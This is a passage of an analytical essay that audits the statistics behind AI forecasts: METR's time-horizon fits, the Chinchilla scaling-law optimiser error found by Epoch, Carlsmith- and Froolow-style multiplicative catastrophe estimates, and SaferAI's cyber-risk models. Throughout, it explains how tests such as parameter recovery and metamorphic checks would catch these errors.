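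The METR researcher answered that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits the logistic curve to every attempt at every task and never calculates an average difficulty for each length. Moss conceded that it was wrong to call METR's figure typical, but doubted that it was marginal either, since computing a marginal horizon requires averaging over the variation in difficulty. METR's side has the better argument about what the method is meant to estimate. Nguyen and Fithian define the curve as the average success rate over tasks of a given length, and a curve fitted directly to pooled results estimates that average without a separate step. The estimate can still be wrong if the logistic shape doesn't fit, as it doesn't for short tasks.

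The researcher also couldn't explain why Moss's marginal figures were so low. For the latest system in the comparison, probably Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 42 minutes, while Moss's model gave about 110 minutes for the typical horizon and 5 for the marginal one. Moss attributed the gap to variation in task difficulty and mentioned tasks as hard as ones 22 times longer.

A rough calculation suggests that this scatter isn't enough to explain the drop to 5 minutes. It uses METR's 50% horizon of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 and Moss's typical figure of 110 minutes, and assumes that a task two standard deviations harder than average is as hard as one 22 times longer. This gives a marginal 80% horizon of about an hour. The rest of the drop must come from another part of the model, such as the parameter that lets tasks differ in how sharply they separate strong AI systems from weak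 ones, or from an error in the calculation.

A statistician who works with METR, probably Barry, had built another Bayesian model and also computed marginal horizons. For recent AI systems, its 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's, rather than ten times shorter. (The comment first had the direction wrong, and its author corrected it after a reader asked.) The statistician's best guess was that the results differed because Moss had used one measure of scatter for all tasks, including those whose lengths METR had only estimated. Errors in those estimates then look like real differences in difficulty. The statistician's model handled the tasks with estimated lengths separately and defined horizons only for tasks that people had completed.

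Moss agreed that this could explain the difference and had already warned that treating human times as exact could affect the horizons. Until someone resolves the difference, a forecast that depends on 80% horizons relies on estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten between two Bayesian analyses of largely the same data.

### How to test both analyses

Parameter recovery would have exposed the bias caused by METR's penalty. The tester gives an invented AI system a known horizon and slope, simulates its passes and failures on tasks with METR's real task lengths, and checks whether the fitting code recovers the known values. One simulation would not be enough, because if the 95% interval runs from half the true horizon to twice the true horizon, the standard error is about half a doubling and a bias of 0.32 doublings would look like chance. Averaging over 100 simulations reduces the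 standard error to about 0.05 doublings, which makes the bias clear. The tester should include a system near the top of the suite's range, where the penalty lengthened the 50% horizon most.

The same simulations could test the bootstrap by counting how often its 95% intervals contain the true horizon. The tester would have to generate new task families for each simulation, because the intervals are meant to include uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

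Moss's model has priors, so SBC applies. The tester should rank the marginal 80% horizon as well as the model's parameters, since the horizon is the disputed number. The tester should compute its true value by simulating thousands of new tasks at each length and counting successes. If Moss's function computed both the true value and the posterior draws, the test could miss a mistake in that function. Moss mentions that refitting is slow, so posterior SBC, which stays close to the real data, would probably be the practical choice.

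A further simulation could settle most of the argument about 80% horizons. It would generate tasks with known variation in difficulty, add realistic errors to the human times, and give the same results to METR's code and both Bayesian models. Because the true marginal horizon would be known, the comparison would show which method comes closest to it. The simulation would also test the assumption that the human times are exact. Ordinary SBC cannot test this, because a simulator built from Moss's model would make the same assumption.

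Neither Barry nor Moss reports running parameter recovery or SBC. Barry uses cross-validation, alternative curves and SIMEX, which adds noise to real results instead of starting from a known answer. Barry lists simulations and Bayesian modelling as future work. Moss reports cross-validation scores, the accuracy of the predicted probabilities and a plot of the leftover variation in difficulty. Moss also acknowledges skipping other standard checks, including testing whether different priors would change the results.

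## The Chinchilla scaling law fit

The optimiser used to fit the Chinchilla scaling law stopped before it reached the minimum. It was minimising the right quantity, whereas the penalty in METR's code changed the quantity that its optimiser maximised. Stopping early made the published Chinchilla fit wrong and its reported uncertainty far too small, and the mistake went uncorrected for two years.

### Three ways to divide a training budget

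A developer with a fixed amount of computing power can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, looked for the best balance between model size and amount of text in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

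In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using a tenfold increase in compute mostly to increase model size, with a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took as much compute as training DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was four times larger but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every evaluation.

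The measure of performance was the loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. Each of the three methods assumes that the best model size N is proportional to C^a, where C is compute, and estimates a. If a is 0.5, model size and data grow in equal proportion.

| Method | a | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute | 0.50 | 0.488–0.502 |
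| 2. Train different sizes at nine fixed budgets and fit a parabola to find the best size for each | 0.49 | 0.462–0.534 |
| 3. Fit one formula to all the final losses | 0.46 | 0.454–0.455 |

The formula in the third method is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the loss and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can fully predict text. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training. This method is the most useful to other researchers, because it predicts the loss for any combination of size and data and not only for the best one.

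To find the five unknowns, the team minimised the Huber loss of r, the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual losses:

Huber(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ, and δ(|r| − δ/2) otherwise, with δ = 0.001.

For errors larger than δ, the penalty grows in proportion to the error instead of its square, so a few odd runs can't dominate the fit. To find the minimum, the team ran an optimisation algorithm called L-BFGS from a grid of 4,500 starting points and kept the best result.

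Training takes about 6ND calculations (FLOP). Minimising L for a fixed C = 6ND gives a = β/(α + β) and

tokens per parameter = (βB ÷ αA)^(2/(α+β)) × (C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β)).

If α is larger than β, the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises with compute.

### An optimiser that stopped too soon

Epoch AI's replication, *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, April 2024), refitted the formula and got different parameters. The last two rows below apply the equations above to both the original and the refitted parameters.

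| | DeepMind's fit | Epoch's fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| a | 0.456 | 0.513 |
| Tokens per parameter at Gopher's compute | 59 | 18 |

Besiroglu and colleagues summarise the ratios as about 70 and 20. DeepMind's ratio rises with compute and reaches 70 at about seven times Gopher's budget.

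DeepMind's researchers confirmed the cause. Their code averaged the Huber losses over the training runs instead of summing them. In principle this makes no difference, since the same parameters minimise the average and the sum. But an optimiser has to decide when to stop. SciPy's *minimize(method=’L-BFGS-B’)*, the documentation for a common Python version of the algorithm, lists two default rules. The search ends when a step lowers the loss by less than about 2 × 10⁻⁹, or when the loss has no slope steeper than 10⁻⁵ in any direction. (The first rule is relative for losses above 1, but these losses are far smaller.)

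Averaging the losses over 400 runs instead of summing them makes the total loss and its slopes 400 times smaller. This has the same effect as keeping the sum and loosening both thresholds 400-fold. The optimiser therefore stopped with the parameters still far from their best values. One of the replicators later reported that repeating the mistake on Epoch's data reproduces DeepMind's published law.

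The same fault narrowed the intervals, because the bootstrap ran the same optimiser on every resample. In an invented example, the best value of a is 0.51, the best values for the resampled datasets mostly lie between 0.49 and 0.53, and every search starts at 0.45 and stops after covering a tenth of the distance to its best value. The main fit then returns 0.456, and most resamples return values between 0.454 and 0.458. Stopping early makes the estimate wrong and the interval a tenth of its proper width. Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the narrowness of the real intervals to early stopping too.

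Epoch's standard error for a was 0.018, so an 80% interval should be about 2 × 1.28 × 0.018 = 0.046 wide. DeepMind's was 0.001 wide, roughly 50 times narrower. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so an honest interval that narrow would need about 2,500 times as many runs as Epoch's 240, or 600,000. DeepMind probably had fewer than 500. (The replication prints this sum as 240 × 2,116, which comes to only 508,000, but the conclusion is the same.)

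DeepMind's resampling method could explain only a little of this. The team drew 100 samples, each containing 80% of the runs. If it drew the runs without replacement, the samples would overlap so much that the interval would be about half its proper width, still far wider than a fiftieth.

### Rounding

A second fault came from the way the paper reported its results. The main text gives β as 0.28, but comments in the paper's source files contain the more precise 0.2849. The difference looks trivial, but β is an exponent on a very large number. For 100 billion tokens, rounding inflates the data term by

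(10¹¹)^0.0049 − 1 ≈ 13%.

The rounding raises the term from about 0.30 to 0.34, which raises the predicted loss by 0.04. It accounts for most of the visible misfit between the published law and the data. The log-likelihood, Epoch's measure of fit, is 562 for the rounded parameters, 838 for the unrounded ones and 880 for Epoch's own.

The early stopping and the rounding affect different results, and both matter. At Gopher's compute, the early stopping moves the recommended ratio from 18 tokens per parameter to 59, and the rounding moves it further, to about 93. Anyone who copied the parameters from the main text therefore started with an input error from the rounding as well as DeepMind's implementation error.

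### Recovering the data from a figure

DeepMind had not published its training results as numbers, so Besiroglu and colleagues extracted them from a scatter plot. They converted the paper's PDF to SVG, a format that stores each point's coordinates and colour as text. Each point's horizontal position gave the training compute, and its vertical position gave the model size. They found the loss by matching the point's colour to the figure's colour scale, which runs logarithmically from 2 to 5.

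The replicators recovered 245 runs from the plot. Its colour scale has only 256 colours, so the recovered losses are accurate only to about 0.01. The vertical axis has no tick marks, so the replicators had to assume each label was centred on its value. They left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, whose losses were up to 70% higher than those of runs with similar compute. Putting these back made the estimates less certain but still gave about 26 tokens per parameter.

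Errors in reading the data could change the fit by chance, but it would be a strange coincidence if they had made the third method agree with the other two. The same data also reproduce the faulty law, which makes a problem with the extraction even less likely.

### Tests that would have exposed it

The quickest test is to multiply the loss being minimized by 1,000 and fit again. Scaling the loss doesn't change which parameters are best, so if the fitted parameters change, the optimizer's stopping rules are affecting the answer. This is a metamorphic test, much like reweighting the data in METR's fit, and it takes one extra line of code.

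Restarts can also reveal early stopping if the tester compares the parameters from the best few searches, which should be nearly identical if those searches have all reached the same minimum. DeepMind's 4,500 starting points protected against getting stuck in a local minimum, but if every search stops early, the best one is still unfinished. Restarting from the final answer is less informative, because the slope there is already below the threshold and the optimiser may stop again at once.

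A parameter recovery test would also have caught the problem. Given losses computed from the formula without noise, the fit should return the parameters used to compute them almost exactly. With realistic noise, a coverage simulation would have shown that the intervals were too narrow, because intervals 0.001 wide around an estimate with a standard error of 0.018 would nearly always miss the true value of a.

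The published results already contained two signs of a problem. The unrounded parameters give an a of 0.456, slightly outside the reported interval of 0.454 to 0.455. The different methods also produce similar exponents that imply very different amounts of data. The last column below uses Epoch's parameters, and the other columns are DeepMind's own projections.

| Model size | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3, published | Method 3, refitted |
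|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 205 billion tokens | 220 billion | 410 billion | 203 billion |
| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 4.1 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 21 trillion | 27 trillion | 94 trillion | 16 trillion |

Hoffmann and colleagues described the three sets of estimates as similar. They noticed that the third method favoured smaller models, and explained that the best model size seemed to grow more slowly at high compute and that the Huber loss gave less weight to the low-compute runs, so the third method would follow the high-compute trend more closely. This was plausible, but it treated a symptom of the error as a finding about scaling. The same appendix table also lists the compute for a 175-billion-parameter model as 1.26 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than for the 67-billion-parameter model above it. The correct value, from 6ND, is 1.26 × 10²⁵.

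### What the error cost

The error had little effect on Chinchilla itself. For Gopher's compute budget, the third method gave an optimal model size of 40 billion parameters, and the other two gave nearly 70 billion. The team chose 70 billion, citing computational efficiency and the size of its dataset. The refitted formula gives 72 billion.

A developer who followed the faulty fit would have trained an only slightly worse model, despite the threefold error in the ratio. With Epoch's parameters, the predicted loss for a 40-billion-parameter model trained with Gopher's compute is 1.978, compared with 1.974 for the best split of that compute. The best split of an 11% smaller budget would also reach 1.978. The loss changes slowly near its minimum, which is also why the data only weakly constrain the best ratio. Besiroglu and colleagues found that their own fit was consistent with ratios from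 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more.

### Where the faulty parameters went

Other researchers used the parameters for purposes that DeepMind's other two methods could not serve, and Besiroglu and colleagues list several cases. Sardana and colleagues used them to work out how much longer to train a small model that will be cheap to run, and Faiz and colleagues used them to weigh a model's performance against its carbon footprint. Corrêa and colleagues used them to choose the size and training time of TeenyTinyLlama, a small open model. The blogger nostalgebraist relied on them in *chinchilla's wild implications*, a widely read post about running out of training data. The faulty fit exaggerates how much data very large models need, as the trillion-parameter row of the table shows.

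Epoch had also used them, including in its Direct Approach, which puts an upper bound on the compute needed to train an AI that can replace human researchers. Epoch reasons that the smaller the gap between a model's loss and E, the more text a reader needs to tell the model's writing from a person's. If the gap is small enough for the model to pass as human over something as long as a scientific paper, the model should be able to do the work of writing one.

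The correction changes this gap much more than it changes the best model size. The next table gives the compute needed to reach two gaps, assuming the best split under each fit.

| Gap between loss and E | DeepMind's fit | Epoch's fit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 15 |
| 0.01 | 3 × 10³² FLOP | 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP | About 100 |

If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, these ratios correspond to about two and three years. A forecast that depended only on this bound would move earlier by that much, but other inputs could reduce the effect in a real forecast. Both columns extrapolate far beyond the data. Besiroglu and colleagues wrote that many earlier results "may need to be revised", but they gave no recomputed bound or arrival date, so the record doesn't show that the correction moved any published AI forecast.

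The old numbers are still in use. As of June 2026, Hoffmann and colleagues had not replaced the original March 2022 version of their preprint. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October 2026, gives the exponent *a* as about 0.45, the value implied by the rounded parameters. It also repeats the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, although the fit it quotes implies several times as many.

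### How fragile such fits remain

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter has held up well. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduces Kaplan's law and traces its disagreement with Chinchilla's to three causes, including the omission of the compute used by a model's last layer. After correcting for these, the paper finds excellent agreement with Chinchilla.

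Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found a possible input error in the original paper. Its parameter counts for 50 model designs differ from those given by a standard formula by 7.4% on average and up to 15.2%. The refitted ratio stays near 20 with either set. They then deliberately distorted the counts to test the result. Multiplying every count by the same factor changes A and shifts the ratio, but barely changes α. Adding the same number to every count affects the fit more, because it changes small models proportionally more than large ones. Over the range they tried, α went from 0.20 to 0.48, which changes whether the best ratio rises or falls with compute. Including or leaving out the parameters that represent the vocabulary can cause roughly this kind of error.

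Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it once seemed, because the second method is biased. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that the true curve of loss against model size is not a parabola. Fitting a parabola can put the minimum in the wrong place, particularly if the tested sizes cover a wide range or are not centred on the best one. They proposed fitting the full formula differently. Once α and β are fixed, a least-squares fit that rules out negative values gives E, A and B directly, so the optimiser searches over two numbers instead of five. They compared this method with others by parameter recovery, a test that DeepMind's fit had also needed.

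A fit can also be fully optimized and still be uninformative about larger models. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, generated ten data points from a curve designed to be hard to identify and found two fits whose errors differed by less than 0.12%. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the two fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed 75-fold. To rule out an unfinished search, they used branch and bound, which divides the possible parameter values into boxes, calculates the lowest error that any point in a box could have, and discards boxes that can't beat the best fit so far. This proved that the better fit's error was within 0.02% of the lowest possible.

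They also ran the standard procedure on four real datasets, including 123 of the runs that Epoch had recovered from DeepMind's figures. With 3,125 starting points, its error was 2% to 180% above the minimum. Other parameters that fitted each dataset at least as well gave compute requirements that differed by a factor of 14 to 146, again at 300 times the largest compute in the data. On data from Meta's Llama 3 models, 32 starting points gave a better fit than 3,125.

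Some of this spread may come from the same mistake as in DeepMind's fit, where averaging the Huber loss under SciPy's default settings made the optimiser stop early. Mlodozeniec and Frei define the standard procedure as minimising the average Huber loss, and they also ran it with the default settings. If their code follows that definition, summing the losses would probably bring the fits closer to the minimum and narrow the range of equally good ones. It would not affect the result with ten data points, where branch and bound had already ruled out an unfinished search.

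## Estimates of catastrophic risk that multiply uncertain factors

Many estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe come from splitting the path to catastrophe into steps, giving each step a probability and multiplying the probabilities. They involve no curve fitting and almost no code. The best-known example, Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), estimates how likely it is that AI systems will seek power in unintended ways and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The argument has six premises, and the probability of each is conditional on the earlier ones being true.

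| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that plans and understands power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Versions that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
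| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith reported the product as about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note doesn't include new values for the premises, so readers can reproduce only the first figure. Small changes to several premises would have been enough, since raising each of the first five probabilities by about 14%, for example from 65% to 74%, nearly doubles the product.

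The arithmetic is trivial. Errors enter when people add uncertainty to the six numbers.

### Factors that move together

Suppose two steps each have a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9, depending on facts nobody knows yet, and both values are equally likely. If the two are independent, the product is 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 or 0.81 with equal chance, and the average is 0.25. If they move together, the product is either 0.01 or 0.81, and the average is 0.41. The general rule is

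mean of XY = (mean of X) × (mean of Y) + covariance of X and Y.

The covariance is 0.16 when the two factors move together and zero when they are independent. The gap between the average products in these two cases widens with more factors. The product of six such factors averages 1.6% if they are independent and 27% if they move together.

Carlsmith multiplies conditional probabilities, so his calculation doesn't assume that the steps are independent. In the example, someone who learns that the first step happened should become more confident that the true value is 0.9, and so give the second step a probability of 0.82 instead of 0.5. The product is then 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41, the correct answer. But people have to do this updating in their heads, and anyone who forgets will get an answer that is too low.

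When either of two steps is enough to cause the harm, wrongly assuming that the factors are independent overstates the risk. The chance that at least one step happens is 0.75 if the factors are independent and 0.59 if they move together. The same mistake understates a risk that requires every step to happen.

The same problem arises less obviously with surveys. If a program draws each factor separately from pooled expert answers, one run may combine a pessimist's estimate for the first step with an optimist's estimate for the second. Separate draws lose the relationship between each expert's answers, even if every expert perfectly conditioned each estimate on the earlier steps.

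A commenter on Froolow's *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022), which drew factors this way, gave an example. Aida assigns a 10% probability to each of six steps, which implies a risk of one in a million. Bjorn assigns 99% to each, which implies a risk of 94%. The next table shows four ways of combining their estimates. The geometric mean of odds converts each probability p to odds, p ÷ (1 − p), averages the logarithms of the odds and converts the result back to a probability.

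| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Keep each person's answers together | 47% | 0.4% |
| Draw each answer separately | 2.6% | 0.1% |

The commenter compared 47% with 0.4% and treated drawing a value separately for each step and taking geometric averages as roughly equivalent. They are separate choices, and each lowers the estimate.

### A survey with 5,000 synthetic respondents

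Froolow, who has a background in health economics, wrote the essay for a contest in which the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, offered prizes for arguments that changed its estimates of AI risk. The fund estimated a 15% probability of catastrophe if advanced AI is built, and gave 3% as an example of an estimate that would change its plans.

The method came from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on why we see no alien civilisations. Froolow adapted Carlsmith's steps to the contest's question and surveyed readers of three online communities interested in AI risk. Of the 42 people who responded, 14 considered themselves at least marginally expert. The program then built 5,000 synthetic respondents by picking one answer to each question at random, and multiplied each synthetic respondent's answers together.

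The geometric mean of odds of the 5,000 products was 1.6%, which became the headline number. Just over half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were at or above 50%. In the comments, Froolow also calculated what happens if each real respondent's answers stay together:

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Keep each respondent's answers together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Draw each answer separately | 9.65% | 1.6% |

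The choice of average changes the result by a factor of 6 to 7.5, and drawing answers separately changes it by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8. Some of the difference between the rows comes from respondents who skipped questions.

Froolow's figures on the lowest answers show how separate draws affect the results. Ten of the real respondents (24%) gave at least one probability below 10%, and one such answer is enough to make the product small. They gave 19 of these answers between them. Separate draws spread the low answers over more people, so if nobody had skipped a question, at least 37% of the synthetic respondents would have had one or more.

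The essay contrasts the 1.6% with 18.7%, which it describes as the estimate without uncertainty. But the two figures use different averages, since the 18.7% is the product of six geometric means of odds, one for each question, while the 1.6% is the geometric mean of odds taken over the products. Froolow admitted in the comments that switching averages was "a tiny bit naughty".

One commenter pointed out that if the program draws the factors independently, the arithmetic mean of the products must approach the product of the six arithmetic means, which can be calculated without a simulation. Froolow did the calculation and got 9.74%, compared with 9.65% from the simulation. The difference is small enough to be chance with 5,000 runs, so the program passes this exact-answer test. The test also shows that uncertainty about independent factors doesn't change the average risk.

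The headline number also depended on a few people's answers. When another commenter asked about extreme answers, Froolow reran the model without the lowest tenth, and the geometric mean rose to about 7%.

### Which average gives the probability

Estimates of the number of alien civilisations and of the probability of an AI catastrophe need different summaries. If there is a 50% chance of 10 billion civilisations and a 50% chance of none, the average of 5 billion is a poor guide to whether we should see any. But if there is a 50% chance that a risk is 3% and a 50% chance that it is 33%, the probability of the event is 18%. As one commenter argued, probabilities of probabilities reduce to a single probability, which is the arithmetic mean of the possible values.

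A commenter who worked at the FTX Foundation made the same point with bets. Suppose a bet's chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, with equal probability, and it pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss. The arithmetic mean is 25%, so the bet gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds implies a chance of 9% and an average loss of $11. Anyone who simulates the bet will find that it gains $5. (The comment gives 9.85% instead of 9%, which is the odds before conversion back to a probability.)

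The essay's own results rule out 1.6% as the overall probability. A twentieth of the runs had a risk of at least 50%, and another 2.6% had a risk between 35% and 50%. Those runs alone contribute at least 3.4 percentage points to the average risk across all runs.

The geometric mean of odds is better supported when the task is to combine several people's forecasts of the same event. Commenters cited theoretical arguments for it and two large evaluations in which it did better than the arithmetic mean and the median. The forecasting researcher Jaime Sevilla usually recommends it, but he uses the arithmetic mean for models with mutually exclusive assumptions. One commenter suggested geometric pooling for each factor and an arithmetic mean over the final distribution.

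Froolow replied that the preference for the geometric mean was weak, had no firm principle behind it and mattered less than the distribution. To show why the distribution matters more, Froolow described a house with a 50% yearly risk of fire if a certain bad electrician wired it and a 1% risk if not. The owner should find out who did the wiring instead of insuring against the average, which is good advice but requires knowing that the two kinds of house exist.

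The survey doesn't provide this knowledge. Another commenter imagined one respondent who thinks a coin flip will decide our survival, and a second who thinks the risk is either 1% or 99% but doesn't know which. Both would answer 50%, and the program would treat them identically. The spread in the results measures disagreement between respondents, whose answers are mixed together by the separate draws. So I don't think the spread supports the essay's main claim, that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

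### Whether the disputed steps are bugs

The program did what Froolow intended, so neither disputed step is an implementation error. Drawing the factors separately was a specification choice, and the essay warned that the method was "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". Using the geometric mean was also a specification choice, but I think presenting the result as the best estimate of the risk was a specification error.

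A metamorphic test shows the problem with separate draws. Splitting a step in two shouldn't change the total if nobody's beliefs change. Suppose half the respondents give a step 10% and half give it 90%, averaging 50%. If the step is split into two equal parts, the first group gives each part 32% and the second gives each part 95%. If the program draws each part's probability separately, the average for the whole step falls to 40%. As the number of parts grows, it approaches 30%, the geometric mean of the original answers.

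Froolow ran a similar check by merging steps until only four remained. Very low risks became somewhat less common, but the geometric mean hardly moved. This stability offers little reassurance, because a geometric mean of probabilities doesn't depend on how the steps are grouped, and the version with odds behaves almost the same way when probabilities are small. Only the arithmetic mean could have revealed the problem. In another check, Froolow varied Carlsmith's own numbers by at most 1% and got roughly Carlsmith's original answer, as a correct program should.

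Two smaller faults had little effect:

- Odds are infinite at 100%, so Froolow changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%, but left answers such as 99.9% alone. A respondent who became more certain, going from 99.9% to 100%, would therefore have lowered the estimate.
- Froolow's computer couldn't take the 5,000th root needed for the geometric mean, so the essay used an approximation. The product of 5,000 such odds is around 10⁻⁸⁹⁰⁰, and ordinary software can't store numbers much below 10⁻³⁰⁸. A commenter gave the standard solution, which is to average the logarithms.

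A separate dispute is about the multiplication itself. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that Carlsmith may bias people towards low estimates by asking what has to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. Asking what has to go right to make one extremely unlikely might give a higher estimate. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith accepted that splitting a claim into many stages can mislead, but said that leaving it whole can hide how many things must all happen. Froolow answered that critics should publish a model with alternative paths, since Carlsmith's was the only suitable model the literature search had found. The challenge is fair, but a lack of alternatives doesn't make the low estimates more reliable.

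### SaferAI's cyber-risk models

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, avoided one of these problems by keeping each expert's estimates together. In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, presented nine models of how AI could increase the damage from cyberattacks, from simple fraud to state espionage. Each model calculates

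expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The chance of success is itself a product, because an attack has to succeed at every step. The models are Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with arrows showing how uncertain quantities depend on each other. Each network starts with the AI's score on a test of hacking skill. Changing the score changes the estimates for the other factors, so the same model can describe a world without useful AI, with the best AI of October 2025, or with AI that can do every task in the tests. AI has advanced a lot since October 2025, so that setting is now outdated.

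The scenario with the most human input is ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each factor and level of AI, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and gave final estimates. With ten factors and five levels of AI, each expert had to make about 50 estimates per round, though the team skipped factors that already had a success rate of at least 85% without AI.

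### From intervals to a mixture

The program turns each set of answers into a distribution. It represents a probability with a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1. For example, an expert's best guess for one step might be 60%, with 80% confidence that the truth is between 40% and 80%. A beta distribution with parameters of about 5.2 and 3.8 fits these answers and has a mean of 58%.

For quantities such as the number of attackers, the program uses a PERT distribution, a stretched beta distribution with a lower end a, a most likely value m and an upper end b. Its mean is

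(a + 4m + b) ÷ 6.

If the expert's best guess is 100 and the fitted ends are 20 and 600, the mean is 170, so multiplying best guesses would understate the expected damage. If all three quantities had this shape, the product of their means would be almost five times the product of their best guesses.

In each run, the program picks one of the nine experts at random, draws every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies them. The results form a mixture of the experts' estimates. Using the same expert for every factor in a run can change the average. Suppose one expert thinks AI changes none of the four factors and another thinks it triples them all. Using one expert per run gives an average increase of (1 + 81) ÷ 2 = 41-fold, whereas picking an expert at random for each factor would give 2⁴ = 16-fold.

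The 41-fold figure comes almost entirely from the second expert, so readers should also see each expert's results separately. The program also still draws the factors independently after choosing an expert, although an expert's uncertainty about how useful AI is to attackers should shift all the factors in the same direction. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives a related example of a missing link between factors: more attackers would probably try if attacks succeeded more often.

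The cyber paper asks experts for the chance of success at each step given success at the previous one, and says this is equivalent to conditioning on all the earlier steps. That is true if an attack stops at its first failure, because reaching a step then means that every earlier step succeeded. But the paper also says that the formula need not list the steps in the order they occur in the attack, so the equivalence can fail. For example, if an attack has ten steps, and half the attackers succeed at each with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1, the true chance of complete success is 17%, but conditioning only on the previous step gives 8%. The practical effect may be smaller, since experts probably imagine that the whole attack has gone well so far.

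The methodology paper also misprints the formula for a stage that needs all of its parts to succeed:

probability of success = p₁^x₁ × p₂^x₂ × …

Here x is 1 if a part happened and 0 if it didn't. If no part happened, every exponent is 0 and the formula gives a probability of 1, when it should give 0. Testing this limiting case reveals the error. The ordinary product later in the paper is correct, so the mistake may exist only in the write-up. But a second programmer working from that formula would reproduce it.

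### Human and simulated experts

Human experts supplied the AI estimates for only one scenario, ransomware, because the process takes weeks or months. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large language model (LLM), to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. They also ran the LLM on the ransomware scenario to compare its estimates with those of the human experts.

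The LLM's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the quantities are multiplied together, being 70% lower on all three would make the total 37 times lower. The humans' estimates implied much larger increases in total risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. If the LLM's estimates were similarly low elsewhere, the other eight models show less risk than they would have with human experts' estimates, though nobody knows whether the LLM's or the humans' estimates are closer to the truth.

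The human experts and the LLM both made mistakes that simple tests can catch. One expert estimated a factor with AI at a third of its value without AI, apparently having overlooked the baseline. The LLM sometimes predicted less risk from an AI that could do harder tasks, although it had been told that this AI could also do all the easier ones. Murray and colleagues had found in earlier tests that the LLM's estimates generally rose with task difficulty, so they noticed the problem only when they combined the estimates.

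In two of the nine scenarios, the AI of October 2025 oddly reduced total risk. The LLM's explanation was that unreliable AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues found that the result also arose because the LLM often replaced a wide, lopsided baseline interval with a narrow, symmetric one. In the PERT example, suppose AI raises the best guess for the number of attackers from 100 to 110, but the ends of the interval narrow from 20 and 600 to 60 and 200. The mean then falls by 31%, from 170 to 117, even though the best guess has risen.

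The code works as intended here, so the problem is with the inputs and how the model collects them. Asking directly for the ratio between the two worlds, instead of a new interval for each, would avoid most of the problem.

Most of the checks in the two papers concern the estimates. One expert reviewed each baseline model, and one checked all the LLM's values for implausible ones. The team also tested whether the LLM could judge the difficulty of tasks, whether it responded sensibly to stronger attackers or better defences, and whether two benchmarks led it to similar answers. These checks can find bad inputs, but they don't show that the program fits and multiplies the distributions correctly.

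The cyber paper prints the baseline and AI estimates for the ransomware scenario, so an outsider could reimplement that scenario. When the paper appeared, its authors promised to release the LLM estimator's code and prompts, the experts' reasoning and an interactive tool. They did not mention the code that fits and samples the distributions, which an independent check would need most.

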